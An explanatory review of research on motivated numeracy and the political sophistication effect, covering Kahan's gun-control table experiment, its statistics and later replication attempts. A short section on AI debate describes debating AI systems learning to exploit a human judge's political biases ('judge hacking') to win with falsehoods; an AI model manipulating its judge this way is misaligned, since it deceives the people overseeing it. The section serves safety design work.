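# The replication record of motivated numeracy and the political sophistication effect

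## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Motivated numeracy is the idea, from political psychology, that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively on political questions. They work out what the figures show when the correct answer helps their side, and settle for a careless reading when that helps it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) proposed the idea in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, after an experiment in which liberals and conservatives read a small table of results about a gun ban. The most numerate participants disagreed most about what the table showed. Kahan and colleagues first posted the paper in September 2013, so some later work cites it under that year.

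Political scientists had already reported something similar about political knowledge. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, gave students a balanced set of arguments on gun control or affirmative action and found that their attitudes hardened, especially among students who felt strongly about the issue or knew a lot about politics. The political sophistication effect is the greater hardening among students who knew a lot about politics.

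Both results go against the reasonable expectation that informed citizens are harder to mislead and less prone to self-deception. Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) quote a standard summary of the older research by the political scientist Donald Kinder, which says that informed citizens hold more stable opinions, cite evidence when they discuss politics and retain new information better. The contrary finding spread well beyond universities. In 2020 the journalist Ezra Klein summarized it as "The smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them" (quoted in Glüer-Pagin and Spectre).

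Other researchers have repeated these studies with mixed results, and part of the disagreement about the results is about wording. Each original finding combines two claims. The first is that people interpret evidence in favour of their own side, and the second is that skill or knowledge makes them do it more. A study can support the first without supporting the second.

### Wanting the right answer and wanting a particular answer

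Both groups built on the distinction Kunda (1990) drew in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* between accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion whatever it is, and directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion. Political psychologists usually use "motivated reasoning" to mean the directional kind, in which people process information to reach the conclusion they want rather than the one best supported.

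Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving mistakes more serious consequences without making any one conclusion more attractive. In a simulated murder trial that Philip Tetlock ran in 1983, people who expected to justify their verdict to others gave less extra weight to whatever evidence came first. This happened only when they were told before seeing the evidence, which suggests that the expectation changed how they took the evidence in and not just how cautiously they answered. Kunda pointed out that wanting to be right is not enough, because people must also have a better way of reasoning, see that it is better and be able to use it when they need it.

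On Kunda's account, people with directional goals cannot believe whatever they like. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they find one. Their goal biases this search. For example, someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may recall past successes more readily than past failures, without noticing that they would have recalled different memories if they had wanted a different conclusion.

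This account leaves open whether skill should help. A person who handles data well has the better method that an accuracy goal requires, but is also well equipped to build a respectable case for something they wanted to believe. Taber and Lodge expected the second result, at least for political knowledge, because people who know more have more material for countering facts and arguments they dislike. The behaviour they had in mind is disconfirmation bias, which means spending more effort attacking arguments one disagrees with than examining arguments one accepts.

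Kunda also recorded an objection from critics in the 1970s, which applies to every study of this kind. They argued that they could explain all the supposed evidence of motivated reasoning without motives. A prior belief, meaning what a person thought about the factual question before seeing the evidence, makes some conclusions look more plausible than others. Someone who reasons from it may reach their own side's position without being motivated to. Partisans differ in both what they believe and what they want, so an experiment that only compares partisans cannot easily separate the effects of the two.

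Kahan and colleagues propose that people engage in identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep one's beliefs in line with those of a group one belongs to. They argue that one citizen's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate or on policy, so being mistaken does that citizen no harm. But the same citizen can lose trust, standing and even work by holding an opinion that friends and colleagues reject. Kahan and colleagues think few factual questions ever acquire this social meaning. Americans, for example, do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

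### How researchers score skill and knowledge

Numeracy is the ability and disposition to use quantitative information. The definition includes disposition because a person may be capable of a calculation but not bother to do it. Kahan and colleagues measured numeracy with a conventional set of short word problems. In one, test-takers are told that the chance of catching a disease is 10% and must work out how many people in 1,000 will probably catch it (100). *Revisiting the Open Sampling format*, a study of risky choice, also uses this problem.

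Numeracy tests often borrow questions from the cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions that invite a quick wrong answer. Researchers use it to measure people's disposition to think again. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, used a question of this type, which asks what position a runner holds after overtaking whoever was second. Many people initially think "first", but the correct answer is second.

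What counts as "high numeracy" depends on the test and on who took it. Kahan's respondents averaged 3.7 correct answers, and a score of seven put someone in the top tenth. Connor's respondents averaged 5.37 out of seven. If the typical person gets close to full marks, the test distinguishes poorly between good reasoners and very good ones, and a claim about the most numerate people depends on that distinction.

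Political sophistication is how much a person knows about politics. Taber and Lodge measured it with 17 factual questions, such as what proportion of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto. In many of their analyses, they compared the top third of scorers with the bottom third. Shorter quizzes are also common. Delli Carpini and Keeter (1993) recommended a five-item index in *Measuring Political Knowledge*. According to *An analysis of ANES items and their use*, which examines the questions in the main American election survey, these knowledge scales are the most common indicator of sophistication.

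They measure reasoning less directly than a numeracy test does. The same analysis notes that expertise reinforces itself, because people who know more about politics also choose different news and have different conversations. A high scorer may therefore be someone who has heard their side's case many times, however well they reason.

### A gap, and a difference between gaps

Evidence is congenial when its correct reading favours the reader's political side, and uncongenial when it goes against that side. The congeniality effect is the gap in accuracy between people who see congenial evidence and people who see uncongenial evidence. The amplification claim is that this gap grows with numeracy, political knowledge or reflective thinking. Four invented accuracy figures show how the effect can be real while the amplification claim is false.

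| | Correct answer congenial | Correct answer uncongenial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low numeracy | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| High numeracy | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

In this example, everyone does worse when the correct answer is unwelcome, so there is a congeniality effect. Numerate people are more accurate in both columns, and their gap is the same size as everyone else's. If their accuracy on the unwelcome answer were 45% instead of 60%, their gap would be 35 points against 20 for everyone else, and the amplification claim would be true. They would still be the more accurate group in both columns. "More biased" in this literature means a wider gap, so a group can be more biased and still make fewer mistakes.

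Amplification is a statistical interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Numeracy would be a moderator, a trait or condition that makes an effect larger or smaller, of the congeniality effect.

Interactions are harder to detect than average gaps. Suppose 1,000 people are divided evenly among the four cells of the table and about half of them answer correctly. The standard error, the usual measure of how far chance moves an estimate, is about 3 percentage points for the average gap and about 6 for the difference between the two gaps. Measuring amplification as precisely as the congeniality effect would therefore take four times as many people. A study that finds the congeniality effect but no amplification may have been too small to detect amplification.

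Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. Researchers often analyze right-or-wrong answers with regression models that use odds instead of percentages. In the original table, congeniality multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.3 among the less numerate (from 3:7 to 1:1) and by about 2.7 among the numerate (from 3:2 to 4:1). The table therefore shows a slight interaction in odds but none in percentage points.

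Researchers use the phrase "motivated numeracy effect" for either claim, which obscures the distinction between them. Connor and colleagues report that they reproduced the effect but found no extra polarization among the numerate, so they are using the phrase for the congeniality effect. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, a study of only 55 people, also found general motivated reasoning without the special bias among the numerate, but they reported a failure to replicate. Anyone relying on the abstracts would count the first paper as a successful replication and the second as a failed one, even though their results on the two claims were much the same.

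### Poor comprehension or group loyalty

Kahan and colleagues designed their experiment to test two competing explanations of why the public stays divided over facts that science can settle. According to the science comprehension thesis, people disagree because they understand science poorly and rely on fast, intuitive judgement (System 1) where the question calls for slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Several scholars regard political bias as a product of fast thinking. If they are right, people with more skill and patience should show less bias, and the congeniality effect should shrink as numeracy rises.

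According to the identity-protective cognition thesis, people's ability to understand science is mostly sound, but conflict between groups disables it. Numerate people have as much to lose from disagreeing with their friends as anyone else, and they are better able to use numbers to defend their group's position. Kahan and colleagues therefore predicted that the gap between opposing groups would be widest among the most numerate. They called this use of numeracy rational for the individual, though disastrous when everyone does it at once.

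That prediction depends on two assumptions beyond group loyalty. The first is that the problem is hard enough that less numerate people often miss the correct answer even when it would please them. The second is that numerate people stop thinking when a shortcut gives them a welcome answer, and do the real calculation only when it gives an unwelcome one. Someone who accepts that group loyalty biases how people read evidence, but doubts either assumption, would have no particular reason to expect amplification.

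Neither thesis predicts a gap of the same width at every level of numeracy, as in the invented table. Connor and colleagues observe that the theses are not strictly inconsistent, since poor comprehension and group loyalty could both contribute. If both did, their effects might partly cancel, and a flat gap would not show which thesis to discard.

People who accept the science comprehension thesis tend to recommend better science teaching, or handing technical decisions to regulators who are insulated from politics. Kahan and colleagues expect neither to end the conflict. They would instead try to stop factual questions from becoming signs of group membership.

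### Why designers of AI debate care

AI debate is a proposed method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced it for questions too hard for a person to answer or check alone. Both systems see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning. In the paper's example, one system proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other proposes Bali. The first objects to Bali because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow these points, without having thought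 of them first. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honest argument the winning strategy.

A judge who cannot take in an unwelcome refutation undermines that hope. The essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier that could extend a strong judge's reasoning but could also reward AI systems for appealing to a weak judge's biases. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call it "judge hacking" when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's errors in this way.

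The 2019 essay asks whether designers can tell good judges from bad ones in advance, and warns that any filter might introduce a bias. A numeracy test or a knowledge quiz is an obvious filter. If the congeniality effect shrinks with skill, the test would select judges who are more accurate and less partisan. If the effect stays the same, the judges would be more accurate but equally partisan. If the effect grows with skill, as amplification predicts, the test would select the people whose accuracy on political questions depends most on which side the truth favours, and a debater arguing for a falsehood would benefit from knowing which side that is.

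## The gun-control table task and the original result

To test whether numeracy widens the congeniality effect, Kahan and colleagues needed a problem that numerate people can solve and most others cannot, and that they could make political without making it harder. They borrowed the table task from research on how people judge whether two things are correlated. Participants read a two-by-two table of results and said what it showed. The arithmetic takes a minute with a calculator, but 59% of participants answered wrongly, which is worse than chance.

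### Reading the table

In the political version, a city government is considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. Officials are unsure whether the ban would reduce crime, because fewer people would carry weapons, or increase it, because law-abiding citizens would find it harder to defend themselves. Researchers have taken one group of cities that recently enacted a ban and another group with no ban, and have counted the cities where crime rose or fell over the next year. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, a later study that adapted the task, print the numbers:

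| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Participants choose one of two statements, either that cities with a ban were more likely than cities without one to have a decrease in crime, or that they were more likely to have an increase.

Comparing the two groups requires percentages rather than raw counts because the groups differ in size. Crime increased in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (74.8%) and in 107 of the 128 cities without one (83.6%). The correct answer is therefore that cities with a ban were more likely to have a decrease in crime (25.2% against 16.4%).

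Kahan and colleagues knew from earlier experiments that most people take one of two shortcuts instead. Some compare along the top row, see that crime increased in 223 cities with a ban and decreased in only 75, and conclude that the ban made things worse. They ignore the cities without a ban, where crime increased in an even larger share. Others compare down the first column, see that crime increased in 223 cities with a ban and in 107 without one, and reach the same conclusion. They overlook that there are fewer than half as many cities without a ban. The instructions that Yu and Opfer reprint include a mild warning that the total in each group "is not exactly the same".

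Kahan and colleagues chose the four numbers so that both shortcuts would fail. Swapping the two column headings reverses the correct answer. After the swap, crime decreases in 74.8% of the cities with a ban and 83.6% of those without, so the cities with a ban do worse, although both shortcuts suggest that the ban works. The numbers stay in place, so the arithmetic is equally hard in both versions. Any difference in accuracy must come from what the headings mean to the reader.

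A nonpolitical problem used the same four numbers. Its rows are patients who did or did not use a new skin cream, and its columns are rashes that got better or worse. It also came in two versions, with the headings swapped between them.

A correct answer does not prove that someone did the calculation, because some shortcuts also give the right answer. In the table above, comparing the numbers in the second column shows that crime decreased in 75 cities with a ban and 21 without one, which seems to favour the ban. This comparison is as flawed as the one in the first column, but it leads to the correct answer. A reader who dislikes what the first column suggests can therefore find a more agreeable answer in the second without dividing anything.

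People with statistical training may also hesitate over the question itself. The difference between 74.8% and 83.6% is only just significant in a standard test on these counts (p = 0.047), and it is not significant at the usual 0.05 level after a common correction for small tables (p = 0.063). In the comments under the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), one reader objected that the skin-cream numbers could not show whether the cream helped without more information about how the trial was run. But participants had to pick a direction, and such doubts apply equally whichever way round the headings are. They could affect comparisons between the gun and skin-cream problems more. In the skin-cream problem, experimenters divide the patients into groups, whereas in the gun problem, cities decided for themselves whether to enact a ban. The data in the gun problem are therefore weaker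 evidence about cause and effect, regardless of politics.

### Four versions and 1,111 people

The polling company YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults, who took part online between late April and mid-May 2013. Kahan and colleagues assigned each of them to one of the four versions, so about 280 people read each table. Each person gave a single answer, which was either right or wrong. The researchers placed people on a left-right scale by combining their answers to questions about party and ideology.

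The numeracy test had nine questions, including three from the cognitive reflection test. Kahan and colleagues used one more of these than usual because they wanted the score to capture the habit of distrusting a first answer, which the table task also requires.

Higher numeracy improved accuracy on the skin-cream tables, as expected, but only at the top of the range. Among people in the upper half of the numeracy scores, 48% answered correctly, compared with 75% of the top tenth, who scored seven or more. On the gun-control tables, 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

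Kahan and colleagues compared partisans by fitting a regression model and using it to predict the accuracy of typical people. Their "liberal Democrat" is one standard deviation to the left of the average participant, and their "conservative Republican" is one standard deviation to the right. "Low numeracy" means three correct answers and "high numeracy" means seven. Since the average score was 3.7, the numeracy comparison is between people slightly below average and people near the top.

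Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer fit their political views than when it conflicted with them, with a 95% margin of error of ±14. The gap was 25 points (±10) among partisans with low numeracy, a difference of 20 points (±16). On the skin-cream tables, liberals and conservatives did not differ noticeably at either level of numeracy.

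The next table shows where the extra 20 points came from. The accuracies come from putting the two numeracy scores into the published regression equation. The differences between them do not always match the gains in the last column exactly, because Kahan and colleagues estimated those gains by simulation.

| Reader and correct answer | Low numeracy | High numeracy | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
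| Liberal, ban decreases crime (congenial) | 40% | 72% | 32 points (±20) |
| Conservative, ban increases crime (congenial) | 63% | 86% | 21 points (±16) |
| Liberal, ban increases crime (uncongenial) | 35% | 46% | 11 points (±20) |
| Conservative, ban decreases crime (uncongenial) | 19% | 20% | 3 points (±16) |

More numerate people were much more accurate than less numerate people when the correct answer fit their politics. When it conflicted with their politics, the differences of 3 and 11 points were too small to distinguish from zero. More numerate people were at least as accurate as less numerate people in every row.

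Conservatives look far more biased than liberals in this table, with accuracy ranging from 20% to 86% at high numeracy. But the two gun-control tables were not equally easy. An average participant was 26 points more likely (±12) to answer correctly when the ban increased crime than when it decreased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not expected this, and they suggest that many people of all political views thought a gun ban would not work. This difference makes the congenial table easier and the uncongenial table harder for conservatives, and does the reverse for liberals. The figures of 45 and 25 points average the two sides, which cancels it out, but the experiment is not good evidence that either side is more partisan.

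Averaging the results from the two gun-control tables also hides a difference between them. When the table showed that the ban decreased crime, the gap between liberals and conservatives grew from about 21 points at low numeracy to about 52 at high numeracy. When it showed that the ban increased crime, the gap grew only from about 28 points to about 40. Most of the growth therefore came from the table showing a decrease, largely because numerate liberals did well on it.

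### Checking only an unwelcome first impression

Kahan and colleagues explain the result by assuming that numerate people check a first impression only when it threatens their side. The table always gives a first impression opposite to the correct answer, so on this account numerate people check when the correct answer supports their side.

When a liberal reads the table in which the ban decreases crime, the large number in the top left corner makes the ban appear to *increase* crime. That result is unwelcome, so the liberal looks again. A numerate liberal works out the percentages and finds that the ban decreased crime, while a less numerate one tries and often fails. When the table's headings are swapped, the ban appears at first to work. Nothing prompts liberals to check this impression, so numerate and less numerate ones alike get the answer wrong. For conservatives the two cases are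 reversed.

Kahan and colleagues use the pattern to rule out the possibility that partisans ignored the numbers and chose the answer that fit their politics. If everyone had done that, less numerate people would have been as accurate as numerate people when the correct answer fit their politics, but they were 21 to 32 points less accurate. This argument shows that not everyone answered by party, but it leaves open the possibility that some people solved the problem and others, unable to solve it, fell back on their politics.

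The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, point out that other writers, including the philosopher Neil Levy, have misread the explanation for motivated numeracy. Levy describes numerate people as recognizing that the correct answer threatens their identity and then holding back their reasoning. But people can't tell that the correct answer is threatening until they have done the calculation that, on this reading, they avoid.

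They also find a gap in the explanation. Numerate people often solved the skin-cream problem, where no political threat prompted them to check. These people seem to calculate by habit, which is part of what the numeracy test measures. The absence of a threat therefore cannot by itself explain why they stopped calculating when a gun-control table seemed to support their views.

The regression equation predicts about 64% accuracy on the skin-cream tables for highly numerate people with average political views. For numerate partisans, it predicts about 79% on congenial gun-control tables and only 33% on uncongenial ones, so most of their gap comes from doing worse than on the neutral problem. Less numerate people's predicted accuracy is about 31% on the skin-cream tables, 52% on congenial gun-control tables and 27% on uncongenial ones, so most of their gap comes from doing better on congenial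 tables. These comparisons are rough, since the two stories differ in more than politics. Still, the larger part of the effect is numerate people's failure on uncongenial tables, while Kahan and colleagues' account is most persuasive about their success on congenial ones.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that the explanation might be repaired by supposing that people avoid calculating on a political topic because they are afraid of finding evidence against their side. They then argue that, with or without this repair, neither calculating nor stopping early involves motivated reasoning as Kahan defines it elsewhere, which is giving evidence more or less weight according to whether it suits one's group. In their view, people who calculate do so correctly, while those who stop have used an ordinary shortcut that they might have used on any topic. Because only the motivation to reason varies,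 they conclude that amplification would not support the identity-protective cognition thesis even if it were real.

Much of this last argument depends on a narrow definition of motivated reasoning. Someone who checks only bad news will believe more good news than the evidence supports, even if every calculation is sound. This is a standard case of motivated reasoning on Kunda's broader account, in which a desired conclusion biases how people search for reasons. The skin-cream results are a more serious problem because they remain unexplained under any definition.

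### Solving and guessing

A small model makes clear what amplification requires. It is an illustration, and Kahan and colleagues did not fit it to their data. Suppose that a person either solves the problem, and answers correctly, or fails to solve it and guesses. Let *k* be the chance of solving it and *g* the chance that a guess is right. Then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*.

"Guessing" here includes taking a shortcut. Because the common shortcuts mislead, *g* can be well below one half. It can also depend on politics, because someone who cannot solve the problem may lean towards the answer their side prefers. This raises *g* when that answer is correct and lowers it when it is wrong.

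Suppose first that politics affects guessing but not solving. People who solve the problem are right in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from those who guess. Its size is (1 − *k*) multiplied by the difference between the two values of *g*. As *k* rises, fewer people guess and the gap shrinks. Numerate people would be less biased than others because they would rarely need to guess, which is a simple version of the science comprehension thesis.

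The next table uses invented values, with *g* at 0.5 for congenial answers and 0.2 for uncongenial ones.

| | Chance of solving (*k*) | Accuracy, congenial | Accuracy, uncongenial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate | 0.10 for both | 55% | 28% | 27 points |
| Numerate, solving unaffected by politics | 0.60 for both | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Numerate, solving affected by politics | 0.60 congenial, 0.15 uncongenial | 80% | 32% | 48 points |

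The first and third rows come close to what Kahan and colleagues found. To produce this pattern, the numerate group's chance of solving the problem has to fall from 0.60 to 0.15 when the correct answer is uncongenial. If guessing works the same way at every level of numeracy, amplification occurs only if *k* depends on congeniality.

A possible explanation is that numerate people who fail to solve the problem guess in a more partisan way than others do. But with *k* at 0.60, only 40% of numerate people guess, so the gap could not exceed 40 points even if all of them guessed in line with their party. The reported gap is larger, at 45 points, though its margin of error extends down to 31.

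Amplification can occur even if numerate people are no more partisan in what they want. The chance of solving the problem is the chance that a person tries to check the first impression multiplied by the chance that the check succeeds. Suppose everyone always checks an unwelcome first impression and checks a welcome one a quarter of the time. Numerate people succeed in 60% of their checks and less numerate people in 10%. With the same guessing rates as before, the gap is 33 points for the less numerate and 48 for the numerate. Both groups have the same motives and the same habit of stopping early, but the numerate group has a wider gap because it loses more accuracy by stopping.

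Describing the finding as "numerate people reason in a more biased way" suggests that numeracy itself makes people more biased. Kahan and colleagues' account is compatible with a milder interpretation, in which political motives raise or lower everyone's effort to the same degree, but effort helps people more if they are good at the task.

The model simplifies by treating people as either solving the problem or guessing. Another commenter under *Failure of failure to replicate* proposed an alternative based on signal detection theory. People have some degree of confidence in each answer, and politics may shift how much confidence they require before choosing one, without affecting how well they understand the numbers. In this version, the gap between congenial and uncongenial accuracy need not shrink as skill rises. Neutral accuracy is 31% for low numeracy and 64% for high numeracy. A political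 lean that raises the 31% to 50% when the answer is congenial would lower it to 16% when it is uncongenial. The same lean would change the 64% to 80% and 44%. The gaps are nearly the same, at 34 points for low numeracy and 36 for high numeracy.

A constant lean therefore produces far fewer than 20 extra points, so the original result, taken at face value, still needs a further explanation. But the comparison shows that a flat gap would fit at least one simple account in which numeracy has no special connection with politics. A single answer from each participant cannot show which account is right, because participants can reach the same answer by calculating, looking at the second column or following their party.

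### How strong the evidence was

The experiment gives much better support for the congeniality effect than for the amplification claim. In the regression model, the term for whether political outlook matters differently in the two gun-control tables has a *z* score of 6.02. The estimate is about six standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance alone.

Amplification depends on a three-way interaction between numeracy, political outlook and which answer is correct. It is positive if numeracy helps conservatives more than liberals when the ban increases crime, and liberals more than conservatives when the ban decreases crime. Kahan and colleagues estimated the interaction at 0.54 in log odds, with a *z* score of 2.17. If there were no amplification, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 3% of the time, which is narrowly below the conventional 5% threshold.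 The result is also in the direction that Kahan and colleagues predicted, which counts in its favour.

They also weakened the calculation by choosing their final model after looking at plots of the data, as they explain. The plots suggested that numeracy helped only above a threshold of five to seven correct answers, so they used a curved model, which includes the square of the numeracy score as well as the score itself. The curved model did fit better than the straight one, but a *z* score of 2.17 has its textbook meaning only if the researchers would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like.

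The choice of the curved model was not arbitrary, and there is no sign that the researchers picked it to make partisans look further apart. They compared the straight and curved models before adding any terms for politics. However, some of the plots they had already inspected separated liberals from conservatives. The curve also affects predicted accuracy at seven correct answers, where they measured the 45-point gap. Their regression table reports the political terms only for the curved model, so a reader cannot see how far the 20-point difference depends on the curve.

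Few participants scored at the high end of the numeracy test. If a tenth of the 1,111 participants scored seven or more, about 110 people did. Half of them would have read about skin cream, and dividing the rest between two tables and two political sides leaves around 14 people in each group. The regression model uses everyone else's answers to make the estimate more stable, but it has to assume that the pattern changes smoothly from one score to the next. Under that assumption, the gap grows by about five points with each extra correct answer, from about 14 points at one correct to 45 at seven. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre remark that the effect seems to wear off among the extremely numerate, where the data are sparsest.

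The margin of error lets us calculate how likely a study of this size was to detect amplification. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so a margin of ±16 points implies a standard error of about 8 points, and an estimate has to be at least about 16 points from zero to be statistically significant. If the true difference between the gaps were 20 points, about 69% of repeated studies would produce an estimate above that threshold, compared with only about 23% if the true difference were 10 points.

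Statisticians call this probability the power of a study and usually want it to be at least 80%. In their appendix, Kahan and colleagues wrote that their sample gave them a probability "well over 0.80" of detecting even small effects, such as a correlation of 0.10. That is true for a simple correlation across all 1,111 people, but amplification is a difference between two gaps, and only the half of the sample that read about gun control provides data on it.

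Kahan and colleagues claimed adequate statistical power so that they could treat a non-significant result as a sign of no effect. This is risky for the two small gains from numeracy on uncongenial tables, which they describe as no meaningful advantage. The margin of error runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 19 for conservatives, and from a loss of 9 to a gain of 31 for liberals. A gain of 31 points would be about as large as the one liberals showed when the answer was congenial. The data fit the claim that numeracy stops helping when the truth is unwelcome, but also the claim that it helps somewhat less.

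Low power also makes significant results too large on average. Suppose again that the true difference is 10 points. A study of this size would miss it about three times in four. An estimate would have to be at least 16 points to be significant, and the significant estimates would average about 21. Kahan and colleagues reported 20, which is about what we would expect if the true difference were 10 and their study happened to reach significance, but also if the true difference were 20.

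The original sample was too small to distinguish between these possibilities, since the margin of error runs from 4 to 36 points. With the same design, researchers would need about 1,450 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points, and about 5,800 for a true difference of 10. Leaving out the skin cream tables would halve both numbers. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, later gave political tables to 2,355 people and found a congeniality effect, but numeracy did not amplify it. They also noted that numerate people in the original experiment might have been trusting their prior beliefs instead of protecting an identity.

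## Repeating the table task

Since the original experiment, researchers have given the table task to people in the United States, Australia, Britain and Sweden, on subjects ranging from refugees to face masks. Most found a congeniality effect, but few found that numeracy widened it. Stagnaro and colleagues, who ran the most careful of these tests, sorted ten earlier attempts by other researchers into one success, six failures and three mixed results. Such a tally depends on what counts as a replication and how to interpret results that fall short of statistical significance, both of which researchers were already debating in 2017.

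### What counts as a replication

The argument began with *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*. Ballarini and Sloman gave 76 Brown University undergraduates nine problems each. Six were political, on topics including gun control, affirmative action and police training, and three were neutral. The imaginary results appeared in tables, scatterplots or histograms, and the labels were randomly switched to vary which conclusion was correct. This within-person design could give the same student both congenial and uncongenial problems, whereas each of Kahan's participants had read only one table.

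Ballarini and Sloman dropped the scatterplot problems because more than nine in ten students read them correctly, which left almost no room for bias. They also dropped the problems about taxing coal because few students had strong views on it. For their main test, they excluded 21 students who had not seen at least one congenial, one uncongenial and one neutral problem among those left. The accuracy of the other 55 students differed by kind of problem (p = 0.008), but there was no sign that this difference varied with numeracy (p = 0.944). Among students who worked without help, the accuracy gap between congenial and uncongenial problems was 25 points in the more numerate half and 26 points in the less numerate half.

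Those two gaps are almost the same, but they come from very few people. If about 19 students in each half answered three political problems each, chance could move the difference between the gaps by about 35 points in either direction. The original difference of 20 points would be well within that margin. Ballarini and Sloman acknowledged near the end of their paper that the sample may have been too small, but their abstract reported a failure to replicate without that caveat.

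Kahan objected to that wording, and the psychologist Mark Brandt argued against it in a guest post on Kahan's blog. Brandt thinks a convincing replication needs a clear definition of the effect, methods as close as possible to the original, high statistical power, full public details and a careful comparison with the first result. He faulted the Brown study mainly on methods and power. Only 1% of the students called themselves conservative, so "congenial" nearly always meant congenial to liberals. The students were also unusually numerate, averaging 6.25 correct answers out of nine, while Kahan's participants had averaged 3.7 on a similar test. As a result, a student with six correct answers counted as low in numeracy.

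Brandt also explained why giving each student several problems did not make up for the limited number of students. Repeated answers make the estimate of the congeniality effect more precise because each student serves as their own comparison. But measuring amplification requires comparing numerate students with less numerate ones, and extra problems add no students to either group.

In emails that Kahan later made public, Ballarini agreed that they should have used a different word, and Sloman accepted "conceptual replication", meaning a test of the same idea by different methods. But Sloman stood by the report. They had taken a hypothesis from Kahan's paper, expected to confirm it and found no support for it, and he said that this left him with less faith in the general rule. That is reasonable as long as the loss of faith is small, because a weak test should change someone's mind only a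 little, whatever the result.

A teaching example that goes back to the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Ralph Rosnow shows how calling a replication "failed" can mislead. One researcher tests 60 people and finds a significant difference between two groups (t = 2.21, p = 0.03). Another repeats the study with 20 people, finds no significant difference (t = 1.19, p = 0.25) and announces a failure to replicate. Yet the difference is nearly the same in both studies, a little under 0.6 of a standard deviation, and the second result is not significant only because fewer people were tested.

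Kahan and Peters replied in 2017 with new data in a working paper whose title called the rumours of nonreplication "greatly exaggerated". According to Stagnaro and colleagues' summary, Kahan and Peters argued that a fair test needs a large sample that reflects the range of ordinary Americans, and that the failures to replicate may come from small convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit. This is a serious objection to the Brown study, but it also applies in part to the original, which was a weak test of amplification. Because Kahan and Peters were two of the original authors, their new data could not settle the matter, which required independent researchers and much larger samples.

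### Other countries and other quarrels

The one clear success on Stagnaro's list is an Australian study by Nurse and Grant (2020), which adapted the idea to climate change. Yu and Opfer cite it as evidence that motivated numeracy extends beyond the United States. Because the study covered a different issue in a different party system, its result supports the general theory but cannot show whether the result on American gun control was sound.

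Much of the contrary evidence comes from a single group. Daniel Västfjäll and Gustav Tinghög of Linköping University in Sweden co-wrote four of the ten studies on the list, so the list represents fewer than ten separate teams.

The Linköping group's first experiment, in December 2016, is one of the more informative failures. Its 1,015 Swedish participants read about Norwegian communities that had or had not taken in refugees and judged whether crime had gone up or down. The researchers set the story in Norway so that people would rely on the table rather than on what they knew about Sweden. Instead of using party, they asked whether people thought of themselves more as Swedes or as world citizens, because Swedish opinion on refugees did not divide neatly between left and right.

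The congeniality effect was clear. When the refugee table showed that crime had increased, 69.3% of nationally oriented people read it correctly, compared with 50.5% of globally oriented people. When it showed a decrease, the figures were 42.1% and 62.1%. The two groups did not differ significantly on two skin-cream tables. Among people who identified most strongly as Swedish or as world citizens, the gaps on the refugee tables exceeded 30 points.

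Numeracy did not widen these gaps. On the table showing an increase, the gap narrowed by about 4 points with each extra correct answer on a six-question test (p = 0.066). On the table showing a decrease, the gap hardly changed (p = 0.852). The narrowing became clearer when the researchers used the full seven-point scale of national feeling instead of two groups (p < 0.01). They treated this as suggestive evidence that numeracy protects people from bias, which seems appropriately cautious because the pattern appeared in only one of the two tables.

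A later Linköping experiment, with 1,211 Swedes, added a second topic. As Yu and Opfer describe the results, more numerate people showed less motivated reasoning about refugees and crime but more about gender quotas and company profits. If both results are sound, numeracy amplifies motivated reasoning only on particular issues. The results could also be partly chance, since repeated tests of an interaction close to zero would be expected to produce a similar mix.

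The group then ran the task in the United States. For *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) asked 1,500 Americans to read tables in the last week of October 2020, just before the presidential election. The political tables concerned lockdowns, face masks, vaccine side effects and hydroxychloroquine, the malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted as a treatment. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They expected Democrats and Republicans to read the tables differently.

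Maguire and colleagues found no such difference on any of the four subjects. In a combined analysis of 880 people, participants were no more accurate when the correct answer suited their party, and numeracy did not change this. The paper reports the results as odds ratios, giving 0.99 for congeniality with an interval from 0.93 to 1.05. An odds ratio from 880 people would have a wider interval, roughly 0.76 to 1.29. The figures make more sense as transformed percentage points, which would put the congeniality effect at about −1 point, plus or minus about 6.

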